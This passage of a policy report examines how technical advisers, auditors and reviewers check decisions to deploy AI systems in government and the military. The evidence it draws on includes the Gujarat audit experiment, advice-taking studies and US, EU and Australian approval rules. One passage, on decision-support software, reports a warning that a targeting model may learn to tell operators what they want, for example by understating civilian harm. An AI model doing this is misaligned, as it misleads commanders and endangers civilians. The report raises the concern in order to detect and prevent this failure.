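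A benefits agency that buys a tool to score claims for fraud would normally have to go through all of this. The officer could ask what data the tool uses and what happens to people it wrongly flags. But many officers trained as lawyers might not think to ask whether the supplier's trial had the same fraud rate as the agency's own caseload, which is a question of testing.

The employer still chooses the data protection officer, pays the salary and writes the appraisal. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany to keep a stricter rule than the EU's own, under which an employer needs a serious reason to dismiss an officer, even for something unrelated to the job. In 2023 the court held that an officer may hold a second post only if that post does not involve deciding why and how the organization uses personal data. A similar rule for reactors would have forbidden the NRC's merger, in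 which the person running the plant also checked how it was being run.

Regulators have enforced the rule against conflicts of interest for data protection officers. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority fined an online retailer's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it, and so was supervising decisions he had made himself. Because the employer knows that the regulator can punish it, an adviser with this kind of backing does not need the power to punish anyone.

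### What officers told the regulators

Twenty-five European data protection authorities surveyed organizations and their data protection officers in 2023 about how the role was working, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most officers who replied said they had the necessary skills and clear tasks, received no instructions on how to do the job, and were usually consulted. But the authorities also found that some organizations had failed to appoint an officer when they had to, and that some officers lacked enough time or money, had conflicting duties, or did not report regularly to top management.

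These answers are probably too favorable. In some countries the authority sent its questions to the organization, which had a reason to tell its regulator that all was well. An officer who had stopped being independent might not have noticed, or might not have said so on a form the employer could read.

Another survey published the same month was gloomier. The privacy campaign group noyb asked more than 1,000 data protection professionals what a regulator would find if it walked into an average company, and 74 percent expected relevant violations. This figure is not a measurement either, because noyb wants tougher enforcement and its question invited a general impression. Both surveys can be right, because an officer may be free to give advice that the company does not take.

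The authorities have not repeated the 2023 survey. Their joint checks since then have covered other subjects, starting with people's rights to see their data (2024) and to have it erased (2025). The survey therefore remains the best evidence on the post across Europe, though it is much better evidence of whether officers feel independent than of whether they change decisions.

### Scoring the posts

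The table rates each post on the four conditions for effective compliance staff. The ratings are judgments. Those for the reactor adviser refer to the separate post, because the merged one has no independence.

| Post | Works among the staff | Knows the rules and cares about them | Independent hierarchy | Can bring rewards or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift technical advisor | Met on shift, not on call | Met | Depends on the plant | Not met |
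| NASA's technical authorities | Met | Met | Mostly met | Met: can withhold agreement |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Partly: approves plans and watches tests | Met | Met | Partly: can hold up a test or embarrass a program |
| Data protection officer | Varies, since some are outside contractors | Uneven | Partly: protected, but paid by the employer | Partly: through the regulator |

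NASA's authorities do best of the four, which fits their handling of the 2006 launch. But NASA adopted this arrangement only after two accidents that killed fourteen people, and the people whose agreement a manager needs are colleagues in the same building. The reactor adviser is the only one of the four who cannot bring any reward or penalty to bear, which helps explain why plants found it easy to use the adviser as a fire chief or telephone messenger, or to make the post a part-time job for an operator.

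The test office fits less well. It scores higher than the data protection officer on expertise and independence, but it lost half its staff on one official's order. Dickinson's conditions describe how an adviser gains influence in an organization that leaves the post alone, and they do not include guaranteed staff or money. The data protection officer's legal right to resources is no firmer than the Director's, because neither law gives a figure. But no single official can halve the number of data protection officers in Europe, because half a million separate employers would have to act, each risking a fine.

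## Experiments on advice, power and independence

A reactor adviser and a data protection officer differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters. Researchers can isolate one difference in an experiment by randomly assigning participants to different arrangements and comparing the groups. No published experiment appears to have done this with officials approving an AI system. The closest ones studied pollution audits in India and laboratory tasks in which people receive advice.

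### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for an inaccurate report.

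In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

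The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers sent engineers to recheck some of them too. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, in a range that held only 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. A proper audit would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

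Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was legal. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Even under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

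The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks that estimate by between a third and a half. Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behavior where a penalty was likely, which fits the idea that compliance staff need the backing of someone who can punish violations.

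### The auditor's fee and the officer's appraisal

A factory owner who disliked an audit could hire someone else, so auditors known for leniency got more work. Similarly, a commander who dislikes legal advice can write a lukewarm report on the lawyer. In both cases, the person being examined has power over the examiner's livelihood. The Gujarat reform gave that power to a third party, much as Cohen wants to do with the lawyers' rating chain. The reform's results are stronger evidence for his idea than anything lawyers have said in interviews, because the engineers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

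But the researchers changed four things at once, so they could not measure the effect of each. They doubted that any one would do much alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and auditors who were checked but still depended on the plants for work would still gain from being lenient. The limited evidence on the separate parts supports checking and rewards for accuracy. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers rechecked their work there. A headquarters that had a senior specialist appraise its technical adviser, but never retested a system the adviser had cleared, would copy only part of the reform.

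The effect may be weaker with AI. The factory owners wanted a clean report and had little reason to want an accurate one, while a commander whose troops will depend on a targeting tool has some reason to want to know whether it works. A smoke reading is also easy to repeat a week later, whereas a judgment that a tool is fit for a mountain winter is harder to check before the winter comes.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to detect capture, which clearances alone cannot reveal. If the file also records error rates, an inspector can look for figures clustered just under the limit. Suppose the rule allows a tool to miss 10 percent of vehicles and most clearances report 8 or 9 percent. The suppliers may have tuned their tools to pass, or the adviser may be rounding down. Retesting a few tools would settle the question, as the engineers' readings did in Gujarat.

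The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment, and very tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

### Why officials discount honest advice

In a typical experiment on advice, people estimate a number, see another person's estimate and may then change their own. Researchers divide the distance people move by the distance between the two estimates, and call the result the weight on advice. Suppose a commander thinks a targeting tool will miss 10 percent of vehicles in snow, the adviser says 30 percent, and the commander settles on 14. The weight is (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.2. If the most she will accept is 15 percent, she approves the tool, but she would have refused if she had averaged the two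 estimates and settled on 20.

People who know no more than their adviser usually do best by averaging the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Psychologists have repeatedly found that most people give it less. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) tested whether power lowers that weight further. They had 254 adults guess the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. All then saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar, though participants weren't told this. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. The group that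 wrote about having power was more confident in its initial guesses but no more accurate.

The researchers found a similar gap, 0.19 versus 0.25, when 126 students estimated tuition fees and received advice of mixed quality. After the advice, the estimates of students who had written about having power were off by $10,015 on average and those of the others by $8,748, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

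An official loses more by discounting advice the further the adviser's knowledge exceeds the official's, and technical advisers exist because that gap is wide. Suppose the official's and the adviser's errors are independent and of the same typical size. If the official gives the advice a weight *w*, the advice multiplies the average squared error by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². At weights of 0.25 and 0.19 this comes to 63 and 69 percent, so the powerful do only slightly worse. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large, the formula becomes (1 − *w*)² + *w*²/4. The best weight, 0.8, would then cut the squared error to 20 percent of its level without advice, while a weight of 0.19 leaves it at 67 percent.

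These experiments manipulated participants' memories of power rather than how much power they had. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, criticized much of the experimental work for failing to rule out that participants guessed what the researchers expected and acted accordingly. Psychologists have also questioned how reliably short writing exercises change behavior.

See and colleagues also studied real workplaces. They asked the coworkers of 208 people about to start business school how open each of those people was to advice. People with more power at work seemed slightly less open, but the raw correlation was only −0.09. Confident people may also be more likely to gain power, in which case power need not have made them less open to advice.

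### Experts and rivals

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used similar writing exercises to test whether powerful people at least listen to experts. In one experiment, 199 students estimated strangers' weights from photographs, then saw estimates from an adviser who had scored either in the top 5 percent or at the median of an earlier group. Students who had written about lacking power ignored experts much less often than they ignored average advisers. Those who had written about having power ignored both kinds of adviser more than half the time.

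The powerful students also reported feeling more competitive when the adviser was an expert. In another experiment, 202 adults all wrote about having power. The researchers told some that they would later work with the adviser and others that they would compete against the adviser.

| What participants wrote about or expected | Ignored an average adviser | Ignored an expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
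| Lacking power | 31% | 7% |
| Having power | 53% | 56% |
| Having power, expecting to compete | 37% | 39% |
| Having power, expecting to cooperate | 36% | 15% |

If these results hold, an adviser introduced as a check on the commander could be ignored *because* they are an expert, and one introduced as a colleague would do better. But there are two reasons for caution, and the first is the size of the effects. In experiments with jars of coins, See and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 in the weight on advice between people who had written about having power and those who had written about lacking it. Tost and colleagues, with 132 students, found a gap of 0.49, from 0.63 to 0.14, which is a very large effect for a few sentences of writing.

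The other reason is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025, after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star* (2025). Gino has denied committing fraud. This paper is not among the four in which the blog Data Colada first alleged fraud, but that does not clear it. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked her 143 co-authors where the data in their joint work came from, publishes their answers without vetting them, so it cannot clear a paper either. Separate work by See and colleagues supports the claim that power reduces advice taking. The claims about experts and cooperation need to be replicated independently before anyone designs a post around them.

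### Knowing enough about AI to doubt it

A short course on AI might not prepare officials to do without an adviser, because people who know a little about AI may rely on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance leveled off only among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their knowledge of AI without teaching them anything, so the result does not show what a course would do.

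*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate an AI model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice.

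The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it cannot distinguish doctors misled by bad advice from doctors who merely lacked good advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that may not help people catch the ones that remain, because users who have seen a long run of right answers have little reason to check the next.

An adviser on deployment has an easier task than these doctors, who had to judge under time pressure whether a single answer was wrong. The adviser can run the system on a thousand cases with known answers and count the failures. This is an argument for putting the expertise at the approval stage, although the adviser still needs test cases that resemble those the system will handle in use.

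### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

The results on confidence fit the mistaken certainty of the operators at Three Mile Island, but fit less well with the successes that military lawyers described to Dickinson. The stakes may explain the difference. A commander who ignores a lawyer risks prosecution, while a student who ignores a stranger's guess about a coin jar risks a dollar at most. The risk of ignoring a technical adviser's warning is somewhere between these, and closer to the student's unless the rule attaches some consequence to ignoring it.

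The evidence on working closely together conflicts more directly. Tost and colleagues found that expecting to cooperate made people listen to experts, while the simulator study at Halden found groupthink when the adviser sat with the reactor crew. The first measured whether a decision maker used good advice, and the second whether a team kept questioning its own view. Working closely together could therefore make decision makers more willing to take advice but make the advice less useful.

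### The missing experiment

An experiment on AI approvals could test several of these points at once. In it, 240 officers and civil servants on training courses would each read files on eight AI systems, four of which the researchers had already shown to be unfit for the stated purpose. A quarter of the officials would decide alone. The others would hear a technical adviser first, and the researchers would vary whether the official or another specialist graded the adviser, and whether an official who overruled the advice had to give a written reason. Officials could also order a local trial, which would delay the decision. Counting those trials would show how much less officials check for themselves once an adviser has cleared a system, which determines whether a captured adviser is worse than none.

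The experiment would need a manageable number of officials. If officials deciding alone approved 40 percent of the unfit systems and an adviser cut that to 25 percent, the researchers would need about 150 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Sixty officials in each group, judging four unfit systems each, would make 240 decisions, which leaves some room for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other.

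A classroom exercise would still miss the kind of capture that develops over months of working side by side and trading favors. A government could study this by introducing advisers at different offices in a random order and comparing the offices that have one with those still waiting. Benefits agencies would be an easier place to start than military headquarters, because many of their offices buy similar fraud-scoring tools and an inspector could later count how many honest claimants each tool had flagged.

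## How governments approve AI systems now

Several countries bar officials from using certain AI systems until someone has tested or reviewed them. None of the main rules creates a post exactly like that of the technical adviser, but some give an expert some of the same duties. US civilian agencies have detailed rules for their most important systems. The American military has strict rules for autonomous weapons but hardly any for software that recommends targets.

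### Civilian agencies in the United States

Since April 2025, federal agencies have worked under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees them. It deals mainly with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output largely determines decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A tool that scores benefit claims for fraud would normally qualify. From April 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet minimum practices, which include testing before use, a written impact assessment, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal.

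The tests must show how the system is likely to perform in real use. An agency without access to the supplier's model or data has to give the system cases and study its answers. This would have helped the director whose supplier had tested its fraud tool on claims with ten times the agency's actual rate of fraud. In a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's own claims, about 10 would be fraudulent. The tool would flag 9 of them along with about 50 honest ones, and even a director who had never read a test report would notice that most of the flagged claims were honest.

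Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it as part of the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. This is close to requiring an expert's written advice on file. But the reviewer does not have to be an expert in testing AI, and the memorandum sets no rule on who appraises the reviewer afterwards.

Each agency also has a chief AI officer, who can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. An official therefore needs the chief AI officer's agreement to skip the tests but not to proceed after poor results, because the memorandum sets no pass mark.

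The chief AI officer can excuse a system from testing but is also supposed to promote the use of AI, and so has a reason to want the system in use. Many agencies gave the title to their chief information officer or chief data officer, who may already be running those systems. The EU's Court of Justice would probably not let a data protection officer also hold either of those jobs.

Agencies can skip the minimum practices for small, time-limited pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them. This is sensible for a real trial but could become a loophole if an agency kept extending one. It is hard to establish how often agencies have used waivers, because they publish the required summaries separately, and a count of waivers would miss the pilots. Nothing seems to have replaced the memorandum. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order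 on AI in defense and intelligence, still cited it as the guidance for other agencies.

### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The main rule for weapons is the current version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once switched on generally needs senior approval twice. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman must all approve it.

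This order is odd because the research under secretary, who oversees standards for developmental testing, has a vote when there is little to test but not once there are test results. By then the vote belongs to the official in charge of buying. The research under secretary's staff can still send the signers their findings, but only as advisers.

Other experts take part through a working group that advises the senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the group's members represent several offices, including the operational test office and the department's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer also advises the defense secretary directly on AI in weapons, but the directive does not require the signers to respond to that advice.

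In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Since the defense act for fiscal 2026, the department has had to notify Congress of every waiver. It must also send the defense committees a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public may not see either. In 2023 Breaking Defense examined a Pentagon statement implying that no system had yet been through the review. Either no program had needed it, or some had received waivers. With so few cases in its first decade, the review provides little evidence about whether experts influence it.

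Many weapons are exempt from the review, some because a person picks each target and others because they defend a base or ship against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The reason for each exemption must be documented before development and again before fielding. An inspector could use those documents to find programs that avoided the review by describing their weapons to fit an exemption.

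The directive requires a fresh review after a substantial update to a weapon, and a change in the weapon's mission, environment or targets can also lead to one. Testers must also watch for changes in operating conditions that call for more testing. If the tool at the regional headquarters were a weapon, the first snow in the mountains would be a reason to test it again. But the directive covers only weapons, and a tool that ranks targets for a human to approve does not count as one.

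### Software that only recommends

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways describe this gap in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that policymakers have neglected such software on the assumption that it leaves the judgment to a human. In practice, the software may settle much of the question before the human sees it.

In their example, analysts ask a system for targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The new option uses a bomb with a larger blast, and the system revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the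 judge advocate must then decide whether the strike is worth it.

Everyone in that room depends on the same software. The lawyer is supposed to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage but cannot check the estimate of those deaths in the time available. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may learn to give operators the answers they want, for example by understating collateral damage. They say researchers have observed this type of failure in experiments and that it could plausibly occur in war. Such a model would have the same effect as a captured adviser. Comparing the system's estimates with the results of past strikes could reveal the problem beforehand.

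Their proposed remedies mostly apply when a system is used. They want the directive to name an accountable person for each engagement and to require operators to review every target carefully at each phase of the targeting process. That would take a lot of people. The military's process has six phases, and US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Reviewing 1,000 targets at one minute per phase would take 100 hours, or nine people on twelve-hour shifts. At five minutes per phase, it would take 42 people. A commander could find nine people, but a one-minute review is unlikely to reveal much.

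*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the directive cover software too. It would count any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that directs the force. This makes sense for future systems but would not fully cover present ones, because a tool that leaves each strike to a person would still fall outside the definition. If the directive treated such a tool as a semi-autonomous weapon, the tool would need realistic testing but not the senior review.

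In section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress provided for a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. This may be the most useful of these measures for a technical adviser, who could then compare a supplier's figures with a common standard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime, because commands will keep using these systems while the team works. Local trials would still be necessary for systems that score well on a standard assessment.

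### What is known about AI in the Iran campaign

The campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported that the US military had publicly confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, also confirmed that his command used AI and said that humans made the final decisions to strike, according to the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

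Other details come from the press. Citing a Washington Post report, Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritize targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways more cautiously say that Claude is "reportedly" part of Maven.

Cooper's statement is about individual strikes and does not cover who approved Maven for picking targets in Iran, which version the command used, or whether anyone had tested it on Iranian terrain and buildings. Officials do not appear to have answered any of these questions in public. Directive 3000.09 did not require anyone to approve the system, so there may have been no single decision to approve it. In March, after the war started, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget.

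The military's testers may have written classified reports, so the lack of a public record does not mean that nobody tested the system. The military had also been using Maven for more than five years, and that experience is some evidence of how well it works, though mostly on familiar terrain.

On February 27, the day before the first strikes, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. Neither side's position in the dispute depended on how well the model picked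 targets. If the press reports are right, the military went to war using a system that contained Anthropic's model, despite the order.

If somebody had approved only one version of Maven, replacing the model would have ended the approval. Directive 3000.09 sets no such limit for decision-support systems.

In March, after the strike on the school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations. A system that marked targets as lawful would be doing part of military lawyers' job. In June Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed requiring a report on AI in the planning, targeting, execution or evaluation of the strikes. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) would give the department 60 days from the bill becoming law to deliver it.

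The September 16 hearing in Congress does not seem to have settled the matter. Oliverio described the witnesses who warned about human approval as critics, and their doubts were mainly about control at the moment of use. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials about AI targeting and protection for civilians. If each approval had required an adviser's written opinion, Congress could have asked for it, even if it had to read it in a closed session.

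### Removing barriers

The rules for military AI may become looser. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which treats slowness as the main danger. It requires suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models, and it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. If a directive rather than a statute created the technical adviser's post, such a board could waive the duty to consult the adviser.

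The June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, has a similar aim. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells the defense and intelligence agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also canceled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had set minimum practices for risky uses and let each agency's chief AI officer waive them, much as civilian agencies do. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement within 90 days that should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

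Some parts of the memorandum would help a technical adviser. It calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range. It also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone in the government would still have to judge what a new version does differently.

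If an agency wants to keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly gone against the administration's AI policy, the memorandum requires the head of the agency to report the exception personally to the White House, in writing, within 30 days. It requires no comparable report when a commander starts using a system that testers have doubts about.

Fielding a targeting tool that works can save soldiers and perhaps civilians, and no file records the harm done by each month of delay. CSIS argues that Russia learns from each engagement in Ukraine and that the United States cannot match it by deliberating. But CSIS recommends experimenting in exercises, where the military can count the mistakes before they kill anyone. Two weeks of winter trials would fit that recommendation well.

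NSPM-11 also told the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, concerned that a hurried update could shorten testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to use their own judgment. By early December the department had apparently not published a new version. An earlier law requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons.

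### Lawyers who review weapons

Lawyers have a firmer place than engineers in approving weapons. Department policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and in the Army this must happen before troops receive it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by Army officers Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, describes the review. The lawyer asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Even if the weapon passes, the lawyer may recommend limits on its use or extra training.

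One office in Washington, the National Security Law Division, normally does these reviews for the Army. If soldiers change a weapon enough to alter its intended use or expected effects, the office must write a new opinion. McKee and Colclough think this process cannot keep up with modern war. They describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks so that the software in autonomous weapons no longer recognizes them. Soldiers might need to update the software within hours.

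They suggest that lawyers in the units could do a first review and send it up the technical channel for final approval. Regional headquarters could approve changes to a system whose basic design Washington had already cleared. A new board could sort the reviews by urgency, with AI helping to screen them.

Moving the first review down to the units would save time and let the lawyer see the problem firsthand. But the unit's commander, who wants the update that night, helps write the lawyer's performance report. McKee and Colclough would keep final approval higher up, which limits the danger of pressure from the commander, though they would delegate more in combat. A senior lawyer in Washington would also find it harder to withdraw an update that soldiers had already used for a week.

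A lawyer is also the wrong person to find the most likely fault in such an update. Software retrained to recognize tanks covered in tires might start to mistake trucks carrying tires for tanks. The weapon would not be indiscriminate by design, so it could pass the legal review. To find the error, someone has to think of testing the new version on pictures of civilian vehicles. A unit with a technical adviser could run that test in an hour or two.

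It is unclear whether decision-support systems need a legal review, because lawyers disagree on whether software that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to treat it as one, which would give a lawyer an early look at tools such as Maven.

### The European Union and Australia

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to risk, relies on the people who oversee a system in daily use. An organization that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), disregard the system's output and stop the system. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems.

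Overseers can overrule the machine in a single case, which is more power than an adviser has, but the Act gives them no say in whether the organization adopts the system. A caseworker at a benefits agency could refuse to act on one false fraud flag, yet have no formal way to report that five in six flags are false and that the agency should stop using the tool. The overseer's competence may not be enough either, since doctors in the Pakistan trial did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training.

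These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Parliament and the member states supported December 2027 as the new date for uses such as public benefits. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

Australia, unlike the United States, is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 of that treaty requires it to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 repeats this duty and also requires following a set of principles and keeping controls in proportion to the risk. According to The Cove, nobody has turned the policy into a standard that a commander could follow when software recommends a strike.

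An Australian commander may also use an ally's software, and in practice then works to whatever standard the ally built into it. An Australian adviser may never see the test records. The Cove suggests that operators read out the model's name with each recommendation, along with any doubts about its data, such as a recent update. Flagging a doubt would not stop the strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards. This is an easy way to get technical information to the commander, but it depends on someone telling the operator about the update.

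British commanders can work with more than one kind of adviser. Summers explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with the law, while a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. Neither is responsible for judging whether the software that proposed the target is reliable.

| Procedure | Expert or reviewer | Power over approval | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, high-impact AI | Independent reviewer in the agency | Written advice on file | Waiver or pilot |
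| US autonomous weapons | Advisory working group, including testers | At most a duty to consult | Exemption, or waiver by the Deputy Secretary |
| US decision-support systems for targeting | None required | None | Not needed |
| US and Australian legal reviews of weapons | Lawyer | Close to a veto, but on legality only | Treating a change as minor |
| EU high-risk systems | Trained overseer | None, though the overseer can override single results | Not needed |

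The strongest power in the table belongs to lawyers, probably because their standard is the clearest.

### Three people in ten posts

All of these procedures need people who can read a test report. The Pentagon office assigned in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) takes this figure from an October audit by the Government Accountability Office.

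*Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the audit also found nearly half of the department's plan for responsible AI unfinished, and that the main council for coordinating the work had gone months without meeting. Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan. Officials told the auditors that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner's NPR report, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The surveyed projects included weapons for recognizing targets and for detecting camouflaged ones.

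Placing one technical adviser at each of the 11 combatant commands would take 11 people. The oversight office is supposed to have 10 and had three. Even 11 would leave no deputies, no cover for leave or night shifts, and no advisers for the many smaller headquarters that use Maven. The operational test office could not lend the staff, because Hegseth cut it by about half.

The government is trying to hire technical staff, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to do so. It also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside the government and a training curriculum for people who use AI in national security work. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

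If technical advisers served short terms, such as two years, they would have little reason to worry about a commander's performance report. But their next employer might well be a company that sells AI to the military, and advisers who hoped to work there would have a reason to judge its test results leniently. Military lawyers have less of this problem, because most expect to stay in their own corps and the law they interpret doesn't come from a company that might hire them.

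## How AI companies approve their own releases

Before an AI model reaches a regional headquarters or a benefits agency, the company that built it has judged it safe enough to offer to customers. That release is also a deployment decision. Executives approve it, and at the largest companies experts advise them. But these experts look for a much narrower set of problems than a technical adviser at the headquarters would. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A model that misses vehicles in snow or wrongly flags thousands of honest claimants could easily pass such a review, so the buyer has to find those faults.

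### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. If doubt remains, the company can turn to human testers and outside evaluators. It has treated some models as dangerous because it could not show that they weren't. Under the rules OpenAI updated in April 2025, staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group uses both to assess the remaining risk and recommend whether to release the model.

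OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several departments. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Of the five powers an adviser might have, the group's is closest to putting written advice on file. Its members work for the executives they advise, as a staff judge advocate works for a commander.

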